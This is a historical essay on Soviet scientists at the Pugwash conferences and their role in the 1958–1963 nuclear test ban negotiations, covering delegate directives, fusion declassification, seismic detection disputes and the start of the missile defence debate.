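Senator Dodd claimed in 1961 that Soviet scientists came to Pugwash as a disciplined delegation, though he had not seen their orders. The historian Fabian Lüscher has since read the orders for the early conferences in the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Dodd was largely right about the procedure, but he did not consider what the delegates could still do within it.

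### Approval, instructions and reports

The Soviet Academy of Sciences, a state body that ran the country's leading research institutes, organised Soviet participation. The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee had the final say on who could go. This was the small group around Khrushchev that governed the country, and at other times it was called the Politburo.

These men reviewed even minor contacts. In April 1955 Russell sent a draft of his manifesto to Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the only Soviet scientist to receive it. Skobeltsyn wrote a cautious reply asking for a meeting to edit the text, and the Party leadership had to confirm it before it went out in June. When a group of parliamentarians held a conference on the manifesto in London that August, a vice-president of the Academy and a deputy foreign minister proposed a Soviet delegation of four, and the leadership endorsed it.

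The leadership also approved four people for the first Pugwash conference in 1957. Alexander Topchiev headed the delegation. He was a chemist who had belonged to the Party since 1932, had served as a deputy minister, and now ran much of the Academy's business as its chief scientific secretary. The other three were Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Alexander Kuzin, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was officially Topchiev's interpreter and aide. Topchiev had already shown that he could handle foreigners. In October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, he met Russell in a Welsh village to discuss the planned conference, and Russell asked him about Hungary. Topchiev replied that he could hardly judge, since he couldn't get Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. He included this answer in his notes of the meeting.

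Delegates carried written directives, as Soviet scientists normally did at international conferences. The Academy's governing board issued these in line with Party policy. The directives for the 1958 conference at Lac Beauport ran to twelve pages and covered almost everything that might come up in discussion. The delegates had to "mobilize scientists" against nuclear weapons and tests, and to present a set of proposals as their own. They had to remind the conference that Sputnik, the satellite launched six months earlier, had opened a new era in which mankind must choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. They also had to blame radiation hazards on weapons alone and maintain that civil nuclear installations endangered nobody.

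Later directives followed the Soviet Union's current diplomatic aims. At Kitzbühel that September, the delegates were to get the conference to condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East, and to advertise Soviet science. At Baden in 1959, they had to insist on a permanent end to all tests and rebut Western doubts about whether anyone could police a ban. Rotblat remembered the Baden discussions as very heated.

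After returning, the head of the delegation reported to the Academy's board, and on important matters to the Central Committee or to Khrushchev himself. In his report on the first conference, Topchiev mentioned fierce political disagreements with the Americans, without giving details, and declared that scientists from different systems could find a common language. Both statements were useful to him, because the first showed that he had conceded nothing and the second justified another trip.

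The Moscow conference of 1960 produced two conflicting accounts. The participants' public statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere". In their internal report, the Soviet delegates wrote that the Americans had made accusations from the start and that Paul Doty had repeatedly provoked disputes. Neither account is neutral, because the Soviet delegates had to prove their loyalty and so had reason to exaggerate the quarrels, while the conference had reason to play them down. The meetings still had to be justified after Topchiev died in 1962. H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly review forum, singles out a report in which a later head of the Soviet group, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, argued for continued government support.

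### Pavlichenko and the KGB

Lüscher writes that Pavlichenko also monitored the first conference for the KGB, the Soviet security service. He cites two earlier works for this, Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) and a history of the disarmament movement by Lawrence Wittner, but no KGB documents. The news site Scientific Russia lists Pavlichenko as assistant chief scientific secretary of the Academy's board in 1957 and mentions no other employer.

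Pavlichenko certainly became more than an interpreter. In September 1986 the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (1986) wrote from their Geneva office to Matthew Meselson that Pavlichenko was back in the city for the official arms negotiations. He had stressed that he and a Soviet general, Chervov, had arranged a visit to Moscow for Meselson through separate channels. Either a KGB officer or an Academy official with nearly thirty years of experience in the work could have done this. The case for his KGB role is plausible but still depends on secondary sources.

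Other testimony describes the KGB watching the delegations. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Derek Paul (scientists), 1990* (1990), the notes of an interview with a Western participant, names a different man, Sokolov, as the KGB officer who always accompanied the Soviet group and hounded its leader. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Unmasking Moscow's "Institute of the U.S.A."* claims that the Party's International Department supervised appointments at the Academy's institutes with the KGB's help. Paul was speaking from memory, and the foundation was campaigning against one of those institutes, but both accounts are consistent with the rest of the system.

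Western participants seem to have taken the KGB observers for granted. According to Sachse, the Americans were not afraid of their Soviet colleagues or the observers who came with them. Britain also vetted its delegates. Before the Moscow conference, the British government asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a team that was scientifically strong and politically reliable. Soviet scientists, however, could not travel to a conference without the Party's approval.

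### Propaganda or access

The Soviet files offer good support for Dodd's view that controlled delegates could only produce propaganda. On 2 August 1957, weeks after the first conference, the Central Committee took up foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's suggestion to use the scientists' movement to support Soviet disarmament policy, and ordered a press campaign and a mass meeting. By 13 August the organisers had 198 scientists' signatures on a statement that praised Pugwash and backed the latest Soviet proposal, an uninspected halt to nuclear tests. Three days later Topchiev and Skobeltsyn published almost identical articles in the two main newspapers, *Pravda* and *Izvestiia*. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the chemist Nikolai Semenov said he was happy to state that the government shared their view of nuclear weapons.

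This campaign was aimed mainly at readers at home. Its effect on Western governments is harder to identify. Kraft and colleagues say that the Soviet bloc's attempts to influence debates about peace are well documented, but that their impact on policy is "far from clear".

The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who attended some of the conferences, agreed in his memoirs, which Lüscher quotes, that Soviet delegates always represented their government. But he thought this was an advantage, because they were close enough to power to take an idea straight to the people who made decisions.

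The best evidence for Weisskopf's view is Leo Szilard's proposal for small private talks. At Lac Beauport in the spring of 1958, Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the idea home and won over Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of it. In June the three men put it to Khrushchev, with a memorandum that called for easing tensions in everything from troop numbers to trade. The Party leadership agreed on 17 June, less than three months after Szilard, who lacked standing in Washington, had made the proposal. The meeting did not take place that year, but Szilard tried again, and the first session of what became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group followed the Moscow conference of 1960.

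Intermediaries sometimes added their own judgments to the ideas they passed on. In September 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a letter and a paper on stable deterrence. Topchiev forwarded the paper to the Central Committee with a covering letter that called part of it a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. He advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union because the editors would have to attack it, which would damage relations with a useful contact. Khrushchev did not reply to Szilard. Lüscher sees the episode as evidence that Topchiev had some limited freedom to act. It was very limited, since he used it to recommend suppressing the paper, but he did so in a way that preserved contact with Szilard.

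Lüscher gives other, similar examples. At Kitzbühel, some Western scientists took a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated the government's position. Topchiev told the Academy that his delegation had persuaded these Westerners that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. In October 1959 he proposed the Moscow conference to the Central Committee as "politically advantageous for us", and so got his foreign colleagues invited to Moscow. Lüscher calls the delegates' skill at describing what they wanted in the Party's vocabulary "speaking bolshevik", a phrase borrowed from the historian Stephen Kotkin.

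All of this comes from papers that Soviet scientists wrote for their superiors, in which nobody would have recorded a real departure from the directives. Lüscher concedes that little evidence survives of the informal talks, where such departures were most likely. Donald Brennan's notes from 1962 help a little, because they record Lev Artsimovich's lukewarm verdict on Brennan's inspection scheme. That verdict was probably Artsimovich's own opinion, since no directive could have anticipated the scheme.

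Weisskopf was therefore right that what Western scientists said could reach the Soviet leadership, but Pugwash was less effective at getting commitments in return. It is much less certain that the Soviet delegates' answers had the leadership's approval. Their prepared statements did, but approving a statement did not commit the leadership to act on it. Soviet delegates helped draft a declaration on the nuclear danger that a crowd of 10,000 heard in Vienna in September 1958. Ten days after the conference's final press briefing, Khrushchev ended his own halt to nuclear tests. A delegate who departed from his instructions over lunch was more interesting to listen to, but he could speak only for himself.

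### Kurchatov at Harwell

Delegates could discuss only what their government had released. Sometimes a government released an entire subject, as happened between 1956 and 1958 with controlled nuclear fusion, the attempt to draw useful energy from the reaction that powers the hydrogen bomb.

Soviet fusion research began as weapons work. According to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001), reactors that fused heavy hydrogen were at first supposed to produce material for bombs. Secrecy was extreme even inside the laboratory. For some time, top-secret reports referred to a hot plasma, or ionised gas, in a magnetic field as "high-altitude goo in a jet". The prominent theorist Boris Davydov was taken off the project in 1951 and lost his job the next year because he knew someone who had once emigrated.

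In April 1956 Khrushchev and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, brought Kurchatov with them on a state visit to Britain. Kurchatov gave a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, called "The Possibility of Producing Thermonuclear Reactions in a Gas Discharge" in the translation given by FuseNet's *The Start of Global Cooperations*. He reported failures as well as methods. The New Zealand newspaper The Press (1956) reported that the Russians had once detected radiation they took for a sure sign of fusion, and then found that another process had caused it.

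*60 years ago*, published by ITER, the international fusion project in France, credits the speech with starting a world fusion community. ITER says elsewhere that no archive or memoir satisfactorily explains why Kurchatov could speak so openly. It suggests that he thought fusion too hard for any one country and was also pleased to show the British that his own country had caught up. He came as a member of Khrushchev's delegation, so he can hardly have spoken without permission. An American giving the same lecture about his own laboratory's work would have needed the Atomic Energy Commission to declassify it first.

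The British government responded slowly. According to Hansard (1956), the parliamentary record, an MP asked a week after the lecture whether the Atomic Energy Authority could now publish equivalent information. On 16 May the minister R. A. Butler told the Commons that Kurchatov's address did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification (Hansard). Britain also had to consider the United States, with which it had begun to share fusion secrets that year. The two governments released some results together in January 1958. On 30 August, 28 months after the lecture at Harwell and just before the second Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, they announced that they were completely declassifying their fusion programmes. *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, a newspaper report from 1 September, noted that laboratories were already demonstrating much of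 the equipment at the conference.

Physicists could now check each other's claims. In January 1958 the British announced that ZETA, their large fusion machine, had heated a plasma to an ion temperature of 300 electronvolts, or more than three million degrees, but the figure was wrong. A decade later Artsimovich's group in Moscow reported record temperatures in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber of Soviet design. British physicists took their own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed the temperatures. Many laboratories then switched to tokamaks.

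The governments gave up less than they had once feared. Shafranov and colleagues describe deep pessimism in the late 1950s about whether fusion could work at all, and by then the aim had shifted from making bomb material to generating electricity. Neither side released comparable information about warheads, which both knew how to build.

### The designers who stayed at home

The release of fusion research made it easier for some bomb scientists to appear abroad. During the atomic bomb project, Artsimovich had worked on separating isotopes electromagnetically to produce fissile material for weapons. From 1951 he ran the fusion programme, and once that was public he had work he could discuss openly and could attend conferences in England. Igor Tamm, who had led a group of theorists working on the hydrogen bomb, collected a Nobel Prize in Stockholm in 1958 and later attended Pugwash. Millionshchikov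 was a deputy director of Kurchatov's institute while he headed the Soviet Pugwash group.

Andrei Sakharov, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who designed weapons at Arzamas-16, a closed town left off Soviet maps, could not travel freely. Khariton, its scientific director for more than four decades, had earned his doctorate at Cambridge in the 1920s and could have taken part in Pugwash without an interpreter, but he became one of the most closely guarded people in the country. Zeldovich left weapons work in the 1960s and became a leading cosmologist, yet the authorities did not let him travel to the West until the 1980s. Sakharov and Igor Tamm worked out the theory of the magnetic fusion reactor together in 1950. Their papers were published in 1958, but Sakharov did not go abroad until 1988.

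Knowledge of secrets cannot fully explain the difference, because Tamm knew a great deal about the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. But he had returned to a Moscow institute in 1953, while the other three stayed at Arzamas-16 for at least another decade and knew the current designs. Unlike American consultants, Soviet scientists had no private employers to return to, so in practice the division was between the Academy's institutes and the closed towns. As on the American side, the delegates were rarely the people who designed the weapons. In 1967 Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of limits on missile defence. American scientists were making the same argument to his colleagues at conferences he could not attend.

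### Sakharov's exile and the boycott

In 1968 Sakharov's essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared in the West, and he lost his clearance. In 1975 he won the Nobel Peace Prize, but the authorities refused to let him collect it, saying he knew state secrets. On 22 January 1980, after he had criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, police seized him in Moscow and sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

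The US National Academy of Sciences, which had made Sakharov a foreign associate in 1973, responded in February by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months, and later extended the suspension. It allowed exchanges of individual researchers to continue and let each American decide whether to take part. Many scientists went further and refused all official contact. Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, recalled in Physics Today that the federation joined a partial boycott, mainly over Sakharov.

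The boycott targeted the Soviet Academy, which had sent Topchiev to Pugwash and still decided which Soviet scientists could meet foreigners. This made the Academy a sensible target, but Americans who refused to deal with it had almost no other way to reach its members. The US academy kept arms control out of the suspension and set up a new committee on international security. In 1982 the Soviet Academy formed a counterpart to talk to it under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, according to Garwin (2025), who knew Velikhov from Pugwash. In November 1983 the Federation accepted an invitation from Velikhov and sent a party to the Soviet Union, although Sakharov was still in Gorky, where he remained until December 1986.

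## The nuclear test ban, 1958–1963

In September 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about a way of policing a nuclear test ban that scientists had discussed at a Pugwash conference in London three weeks earlier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban since 1958, after an official meeting of scientists prepared the ground. The negotiations ended in a treaty that avoided the problem the scientists had spent most of their time on.

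### The Conference of Experts

Washington and Moscow had both suggested in 1957 that a test ban could be a first step towards disarmament, but the Americans wanted scientists to settle how to detect violations before diplomats negotiated anything. Khrushchev thought this was a way to delay a ban, and said that technical experts could not solve political problems. Kai-Henrik Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) dates the change in the Soviet position to the spring of 1958. Eisenhower repeated the proposal in a letter of 28 April, and Khrushchev accepted it a month later.

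Wiesner reported to PSAC and the president that spring, after Lac Beauport. On 17 April the White House sent senior officials PSAC's advice that a lasting halt to tests, after that summer's American series, would be greatly to the country's technical advantage. PSAC's stated reason was that the United States led in weapons and could not otherwise keep its lead. It could reach that judgement without hearing from Soviet scientists, so the timing is weak evidence that Pugwash influenced the advice.

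The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, while the East sent separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article he wrote while working for the CIA, Herbert Scoville noted that the last three delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently prepared. The leading Americans disagreed about a ban. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Californian laboratory that then included Livermore, opposed it. The physicist Robert Bacher was moderately in favour, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral.

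John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said the Americans had complete authority to treat detection as a technical matter, and he foresaw no need for political guidance. The Soviet scientists clearly had political guidance. They spent the first two days seeking a promise that tests would stop if the conference succeeded, then asked for a day's delay, evidently to consult Moscow, and dropped the demand.

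Explosions in the air and under the sea were easier to detect, because they produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up far away. An underground explosion may produce only a tremor, much like a small earthquake. The best way to tell the two apart is by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The experts agreed that this method required a strong signal at a minimum of five well-placed stations.

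This requirement determined the size of the network. The Western team calculated that identifying underground explosions of one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, would take some 650 control posts worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for five kilotons. It wanted 160 to 170 posts on land for this, while the Soviets wanted 130. Shortly before the talks ended, the Soviets accepted the Western figure. Sixty of these posts would be on islands, and about ten ships would supplement the land network. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with a staff of 30 or more.

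Even with this network, 20 to 100 tremors a year at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion might be either earthquakes or bombs. Inspectors would have to visit each site, look for tunnels and recent digging, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet down for radioactive material. The Soviets kept putting off committing to such visits in writing but accepted the principle at the end. Scoville thought this was perhaps their most important concession.

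Evidence changed minds in Geneva. The Soviets at first claimed, on theoretical grounds, that microphones could pick up explosions at very long range. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of actual tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter. After some argument, the Soviets accepted the Western text almost unchanged. Unlike the participants at Pugwash, these scientists spoke for their governments, and they could use any data those governments had chosen to release.

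The scientists could also embarrass themselves. One American argued that testers could block the radio signal from an explosion, and cited a shallow underground test. Under questioning, he had to admit that the bomb had been 75 feet down. The Soviets found this very funny and never fully accepted the argument, even when the Americans produced better data.

Scoville came away convinced that the Soviet Union was not planning to cheat. Its delegates had pressed for a network that could detect very small explosions, which a government planning secret tests would hardly want. He expected Moscow to end a testing halt openly rather than risk being caught. It did resume testing openly in September 1961, although there was still no signed agreement for it to break.

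### New data and the muffled bomb

The experts had based their estimates for underground explosions on seismic signals from a single test, the 1.7-kiloton American explosion Rainier of September 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic records. These records suggested that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959 at the treaty negotiations, which had opened in Geneva the previous October. The Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data and did not agree to a second meeting of experts until November 1959.

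Fisk and the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov again led their delegations. The Americans included Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and Harold Brown of Livermore. William Penney led the small British team. The two sides looked at the same explosions and found different relations between the yield, *Y*, in kilotons and the magnitude of the tremor, *M*:

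- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. They give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons. The dispute was therefore mainly about small explosions, and it mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are so common. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, while the Soviets first said 7,400 and then 3,000.

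The Soviet scientists got their result by leaving out the smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes. They also rejected readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where they considered measurements unreliable. They attacked the standard American seismograph as well. The statistician John Tukey replied that his profession would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who worked like this.

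A theory from the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, made matters worse. At Edward Teller's suggestion, its physicists had calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, because the pressure on the walls would be too low to crush the rock. A 300-kiloton bomb, with twenty times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, might then look like a one-kiloton bomb. One Soviet seismologist answered that a cavity would have essentially no effect, and another that it might even strengthen the signal.

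The meeting ended without agreement. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but he found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. Bethe lends the American position some credibility, because he strongly favoured a test ban but still defended the cavity theory, which damaged the ban's prospects. A Soviet delegate could hardly have done the same, since even the Soviet delegates to Pugwash had orders that year to rebut Western doubts about policing a ban.

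### Wiesner as a link

Wiesner attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow at the end of 1960, weeks after Kennedy's election, and became Kennedy's science adviser in January. Soviet scientists who had met him as an MIT professor now knew someone with direct access to the president.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner recalled that Kennedy suggested he find out what the Russians he knew were thinking. He came back convinced that the Soviets did not intend to make a deal on a test ban, but he was not certain they would resume testing. His contacts had given him a correct sense of the Soviet mood without revealing that tests were planned. After the Soviet tests started, he advised Kennedy against resuming American ones. Kennedy resumed them under heavy pressure from the military, the laboratories, Congress and the newspapers.

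### The black boxes

By the summer of 1962 the disagreement had narrowed. Both sides accepted that each country could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own instruments. For underground tests, the Americans and the British still wanted some detection stations on Soviet territory and a number of obligatory inspections. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its earlier acceptance of inspection in November 1961.

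In September 1962, scientists at the London Pugwash conference discussed automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes. These sealed, unmanned instruments would record tremors near earthquake zones and help outsiders tell earthquakes from explosions without stationing foreigners in the Soviet Union. In a letter to Kennedy on 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) called the idea "a sort of mechanical control without men", credited it to the British scientists Edward Bullard and Penney, and offered to accept two or three stations on Soviet territory. He wrote that American and Soviet participants had both approved the idea, so "it appears that the scientists are already in agreement", and the governments could move ahead quickly.

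Penney was an especially confusing messenger because he attended as a private person but was still a senior official of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and had led the British team at the official talks of 1959.

Kennedy replied in October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the suggestions were interesting. His scientists thought many more than two or three stations would be necessary, and he still wanted a modest number of inspections. On 19 December, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev proposed three locations for automatic stations, offered two or three inspections a year, and again said the Americans had agreed to the black boxes.

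Kennedy (1963) was blunter this time. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December and published in January, he objected that the three sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, and that stations there would help detect tremors but do little to identify them. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, and several near Tashkent, in Central Asia. He also said that none of the American scientists who had signed the London statement represented the government, had consulted responsible officials, or was a seismologist. In his view, their signatures meant only that the idea deserved further study.

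Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed about whose idea it was. In October Kennedy had followed Khrushchev in attributing it to Bullard and Penney, but in December he wrote that officials had reported it to him as a Soviet proposal. Both versions could be partly true if the British suggested the idea and American and Soviet scientists then signed a common text.

Kennedy was entitled to say that the Americans were private citizens who did not speak for his government, but Khrushchev had little reason to take that distinction seriously. His own scientists would not have signed without expecting his approval, and he had heard that the Americans were "very prominent".

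He agreed in January to move two of the three stations. In the spring the Americans wanted seven stations and the Soviets offered three, but by then the stations had little technical value. Wiesner told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that they would add relatively little to the detection system and complicate its operation. The United States could accept three or none.

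### Two or three inspections

The number of inspections was a harder problem. The United States originally based its figure on a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had said their country had no more than 60 of these a year, which gave 12 inspections. The Americans thought there could be 100, which gave 20. Better instruments later allowed the United States to ask for fewer.

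| Date | American request, per year | Soviet offer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | None after November 1961 |
| November and December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

In theory, seven inspections would have been more likely to detect a secret test than three. If a government hid ten tests among 60 unexplained tremors and inspectors chose at random which to visit, three visits would have about a 43 per cent chance of including at least one test, and seven about 74 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But in the 1986 interview, Wiesner said that most of those involved never expected to carry out an inspection. He said the main purpose of inspections was to prevent opponents at home from claiming that the Russians were testing in secret and that nobody could prove otherwise. The exact number "really didn't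 matter", he said, and five would have been a good compromise.

Khrushchev believed, or said he believed, the Americans had already agreed to his number of inspections. In his December letter he implied that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections might be enough. In February 1963 Kuznetsov told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean had been willing to accept three inspections and three automatic stations.

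Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied this in detail. By his account, Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether two or three inspections would do. Dean replied "emphatically no", but added that the Soviets would find the Americans reasonable if they accepted the principle of inspection. When they met again the day after the American elections in November, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number. Dean explained that the number could come down from twelve, but to nearer eight or ten than two or three. Kuznetsov said his government would never agree to that many. Dean argued that a quota of two or three really meant one, because a government would always want to keep something in reserve and would have to argue over using the rest.

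Dean wrote his account three months later, to defend himself and for the conference record. But he says he reported the conversation to the State Department at the time, and he describes Kuznetsov's objections as well as his own position. His vaguer remarks in October could have encouraged the Soviets. If his account of the November meeting is accurate, they should have understood his position clearly after it.

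The other possible source was Wiesner. In *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Rusk recorded what Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, had told him about a visit to Moscow in December 1962. Zhukov, a Soviet contact whom Khrushchev had advised Cousins to see again, claimed Wiesner had told him that two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov said Soviet leaders felt they "had been hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected the offer.

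The secretary of state was therefore recording Cousins's account of Zhukov's account of what Wiesner had said. The dates also fit poorly, because Kennedy did not answer Khrushchev's December offer until the 28th. But Wiesner did think the exact number was unimportant, and he may well have sounded more flexible than his government. His closeness to Kennedy as science adviser made him worth talking to, but it also made his casual remarks risky, because a Soviet listener could easily have taken his personal opinion as a hint from the president.

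The figure of two or three cannot have come from these conversations, since Kennedy noted that the Soviet Union had mentioned it some time before. At most, the conversations persuaded Khrushchev that two or three would now be enough. He also had a motive for saying that the Americans had misled him. According to Wiesner, Khrushchev later told an American journalist that he had not dared to go back to his colleagues for a higher number, because they would have said that Kennedy was making a fool of him.

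By January 1963 the two sides no longer misunderstood each other. William Foster, the head of the American arms-control agency, met two Soviet diplomats ten times that month in New York and Washington. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that the Soviets handed over a list of 73 seismic stations in their country and data on background noise at the proposed sites. The Soviets ended the talks on 31 January. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner worried that Washington had no clear position on many issues besides the number of inspections, and that this could make it look as though the United States did not seriously want a treaty.

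In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that they had reduced their demand from about twenty inspections to seven, and that the gap between that and his offer of three "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). The newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* said that month that the two governments had also suggested a total number of inspections over seven years, believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw even his existing offer.

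Wiesner looked for an inspection formula that both leaders could defend. About 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35 per cent in Kamchatka, remote places where there was little to spy on. His memorandum to Kennedy proposed 15 inspections over five years for the whole country and a separate ten for the Kuriles, with no more than four of the first group and three of the second in any one year. Khrushchev could say he had kept to an average of three a year for the country as a whole, while the Americans could carry out seven in a single year. On 19 June Wiesner sent a longer version to Averell Harriman, whom Kennedy was about to send to Moscow. The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections.

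### The treaty without inspectors

Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham first met Khrushchev on 15 July 1963. Less than two weeks later, Khrushchev (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, welcomed an agreed draft treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The three foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 5 August.

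Since the parties already trusted their own instruments to detect the banned tests, they needed no inspectors, control posts or black boxes. Khrushchev had objected to this kind of treaty in his letter of September 1962, arguing that it would mislead the public into thinking the arms race was ending while underground tests produced new weapons. He would accept it only with a moratorium on underground tests, lasting, for example, five years. Kennedy had refused because he did not feel justified in asking the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the underground talks failed. In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped the condition.

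His prediction was right. The nuclear powers later carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Meanwhile, the Pentagon increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard negotiators had wanted in 1963. American scientists did not set up their own instruments near a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan until 1986.

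### Who deserves the credit

Scientists made this treaty possible mainly by separating the problems. The 1958 conference established which explosions were easy to detect and which were not, and the failed meeting of 1959 showed everyone how hard it was to detect underground tests. Once the diplomats gave up on banning those tests, little technical disagreement remained. Official delegations did this work. Pugwash's main contribution in 1962 was the black box proposal, which the treaty did not require. Solly Zuckerman's later tribute to pressure from Pugwash may still be fair, since Khrushchev used the proposal to return to the idea of foreign instruments on Soviet soil, but that pressure did not produce the agreed terms.

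The Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders a stronger motive to keep pursuing a test ban, but it does not explain the terms on which they settled. Wiesner thought the crisis prepared the way by making the risks of a ban look small compared with the risk of war, and Khrushchev said in his December letter that the end of the crisis had made a ban possible. But Kennedy had already written in his early October letter, before the crisis, that the two sides were close to a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the sea. The crisis also did not prevent the deadlock over inspections in the following months.

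Those terms owe much more to public anger over fallout. Von Hippel describes how volunteers in St Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, in which scientists found easily measurable levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Linus Pauling and Andrei Sakharov separately estimated that carbon-14 from atmospheric tests would eventually cause millions of cases of serious illness. Wiesner remembered women protesting outside the White House every morning, and Kennedy telling him, "Your ladies are out there again." The treaty drove tests underground, which addressed most of the protesters' concerns. Scientists added a good deal to this pressure by informing the public. Sakharov had less success in private. When he told Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

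Governments had other reasons as well. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the concerns behind the American negotiating position included pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme and the danger that more countries would get the bomb.

Cousins was useful in a different way, as a messenger. He told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that Eisenhower had asked him in 1959 to explore private dialogues between American and Soviet citizens, since diplomats feared that the slightest concession would look like weakness. In December 1962 he was in Moscow on a mission for the Vatican, and he returned the following April. He told Washington that Soviet leaders felt deceived, and that Khrushchev needed results to defend his policy of seeking agreements with the West. *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John* (Cousins, 1971)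 attributes the new hopefulness of 1963 largely to those three men. Cousins had carried messages between them and was hardly a neutral judge. But he knew no nuclear secrets and held no office, so nobody in Moscow could mistake his views on inspection numbers for an American offer.

In the end, the two leaders decided how much opposition at home they were willing to face. Senators had warned Kennedy that they might reject a comprehensive ban, and Khrushchev apparently felt he could not ask his colleagues for more than three inspections. After the treaty, Kennedy toured the country to talk about the environment and found that audiences were much more interested in the test ban. According to Wiesner, Kennedy came back thinking he would probably have fought harder for a comprehensive ban if he had known how much support there was.

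## The argument over missile defence, 1964–1972

In January 1964, six months after the test ban talks ended in Moscow, American scientists argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. They wanted their Soviet colleagues to give up the common-sense belief that a country is safer if it can shoot down the missiles aimed at it. The black boxes of 1962, by contrast, had been a technical proposal, and Khrushchev could bargain over how many to accept. The Soviet Union was already building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system of radars and interceptor missiles around Moscow. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that severely restricted such defences, and Pugwash has claimed a share of the credit ever since.

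### Why a defence might make things worse

Gell-Mann, a particle physicist who co-wrote the Udaipur paper, set out the argument in a recorded interview many years later. He said that a defence could never seriously protect cities, because an attacker had too many ways to defeat or bypass it. But military planners on the other side would fear that it might blunt their retaliation, so they would build more missiles to compensate. It would also make a crisis more dangerous, because a country that struck first might hope that its defences, which could never cope with the enemy's whole force, could cope with whatever was left of it.

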